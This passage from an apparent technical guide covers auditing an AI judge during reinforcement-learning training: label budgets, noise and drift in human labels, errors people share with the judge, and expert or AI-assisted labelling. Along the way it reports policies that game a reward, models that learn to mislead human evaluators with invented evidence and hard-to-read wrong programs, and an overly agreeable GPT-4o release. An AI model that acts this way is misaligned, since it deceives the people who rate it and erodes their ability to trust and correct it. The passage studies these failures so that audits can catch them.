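| Check of the checkpoint at step 150 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Retraining the judge | 250 | 750 |
| Testing the new judge | 200 | 550 |
| Trickle, steps 151–600, one label every two steps | 225 | 325 |
| Reserve for a second alarm or a final audit | 325 | 0 |

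Halving the trickle saves labels but slows detection. The test would take about 37 steps to detect a rise in the false-positive rate to 55% at one label per step, and about 73 at half that rate, plus the labelling delay. An audit of 100 labels every 100 steps uses as many labels as the one-per-step trickle and would take 50 steps on average. The trickle is much worse at detecting small rises, since a false-positive rate of 30% barely raises the test's total.

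The new judge needs monitoring because a repair may hold only for a limited amount of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on repaired rewards for longer than the policies trained during the repair. The extra training improved the result in a simulated pandemic, but performance deteriorated in a simulated glucose-monitoring task. The paper advises training for about as many steps as the repair used.

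If the second judge fails in the same way, more labels may not fix the problem. In *What Broke & Why*, the policy collected points for good behaviour without getting more answers right. Changing the weights of those points only moved the exploit elsewhere. The fix was to award the points only when the answer was correct.

### Noise and drift in human labels

The worked run treats one person's verdict as the truth, but people disagree, even with themselves. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers label the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets in eight batches. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.98 when they labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. These figures don't show why agreement differed, and annotators working at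 the same moment may have influenced one another. Two of the three also showed patterns that suggest they were labelling without paying close attention.

The same person may give the same output very different scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored a chatbot's word-for-word repetition of the prompt at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The analysis covers only inconsistent cases, so it doesn't show how common they are.

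Hidden repeats can detect a large change in standards but not a small one. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked items from research papers as annoying or not, and each saw 80 items again without being told. One gave the same label to 61 of the repeats and the other to 67. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, yet only two of that annotator's repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way. The 40 repeats in the worked run would be even less able to detect a small change.

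Annotators can also improve. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unassisted raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in a later one, when the pool had more practice. Suppose such raters audit a judge that is 80% accurate and whose mistakes are independent of theirs. Agreement would rise from 65% in the first wave to 70% in the later one even if the judge had not changed. If the judge's accuracy had fallen to 73% in the meantime, agreement would still be 65%, so the audit would not reveal the decline.

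### Errors that people share with the judge

Training may also change the outputs in ways that make people worse at judging them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with models of 7 billion parameters that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers and compared the evaluators' mistakes before and after training:

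| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests that imitate human checks | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but correctness barely improved. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Wrong programs became harder to read and passed the few tests that evaluators wrote, often after evaluators had spent slightly more time on them. Models trained on the true answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

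The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, and these models are now old and small. *The Policy Cliff* treats the result as an example of an abrupt jump, but Wen and colleagues compared the models only before and after training, so a gradual change would fit their results equally well.

Later work supports this less directly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction while increasing all four kinds of misleading language measured on one benchmark. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), people preferred sales texts from a model trained on a simulated audience to the original model's texts in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that training on a simulated audience can sway real people, but the comparisons did not measure whether the texts were true. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which biases in preference data lead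 a trained model to agree with users more.

When the judge and the annotators make the same mistakes, more frequent audits only make the team more confident in the wrong figures. Suppose half of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The judge accepts every correct output and 400 of the wrong ones. Annotators also accept every correct output, along with 300 of the wrong ones that the judge accepted. They call only 200 outputs bad, and the judge accepted 100 of those, so the audit estimates a false-positive rate of 50% when the true rate is 80%. It also estimates that 80% of the outputs are good, when only 50% are.

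OpenAI's release of an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in 2025 shows how several checks can share an error. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* reports that automated evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model in live tests seemed to like it. OpenAI thinks that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and Willison (2025), a software developer, considered it the biggest mistake to trust the automated evaluations and live tests over these testers. OpenAI later went back to an earlier version (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

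### Expert and assisted labels

Adding more annotators of the same kind may not solve the problem. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible. An expert with time to open the references can check their credibility, which is more useful to an audit than another quick opinion.

Because experts are expensive, a team can have them check a random part of an ordinary audit. In the example with 1,000 outputs, suppose annotators label 300 and call 80% good. Experts re-examine 60 of these and find 18 (30%) that the annotators wrongly accepted. Subtracting 30 points from 80% gives an estimate of 50%, with a standard error of about 6 points. This is prediction-powered inference with annotators in place of the judge. If an expert label costs as much as five ordinary ones, the 60 expert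 labels double the price of the audit.

AI assistance is cheaper, but it can reintroduce the judge's errors. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model that searched the web and rated 1,918 sentences, matching high-quality human labels 87.7% of the time. They then had people rate the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. The majority vote of unassisted people was right on 71.3% of these, against 60.5% for the model. Using the human votes for those sentences and the model's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

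Giving the raters the model's search results and quoted evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. The evidence helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing the model's verdict together with its reasoning or confidence made raters copy its mistakes.

An audit during training that sends people only the low-confidence cases would miss the judge's confident mistakes. The benefit of assistance may also be temporary. In the later wave, when unassisted raters had become more accurate, showing raters the evidence no longer improved ratings significantly, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence made ratings worse. A team that assists its annotators should leave a random share of labels unassisted in every audit, so it can tell when assistance stops helping.
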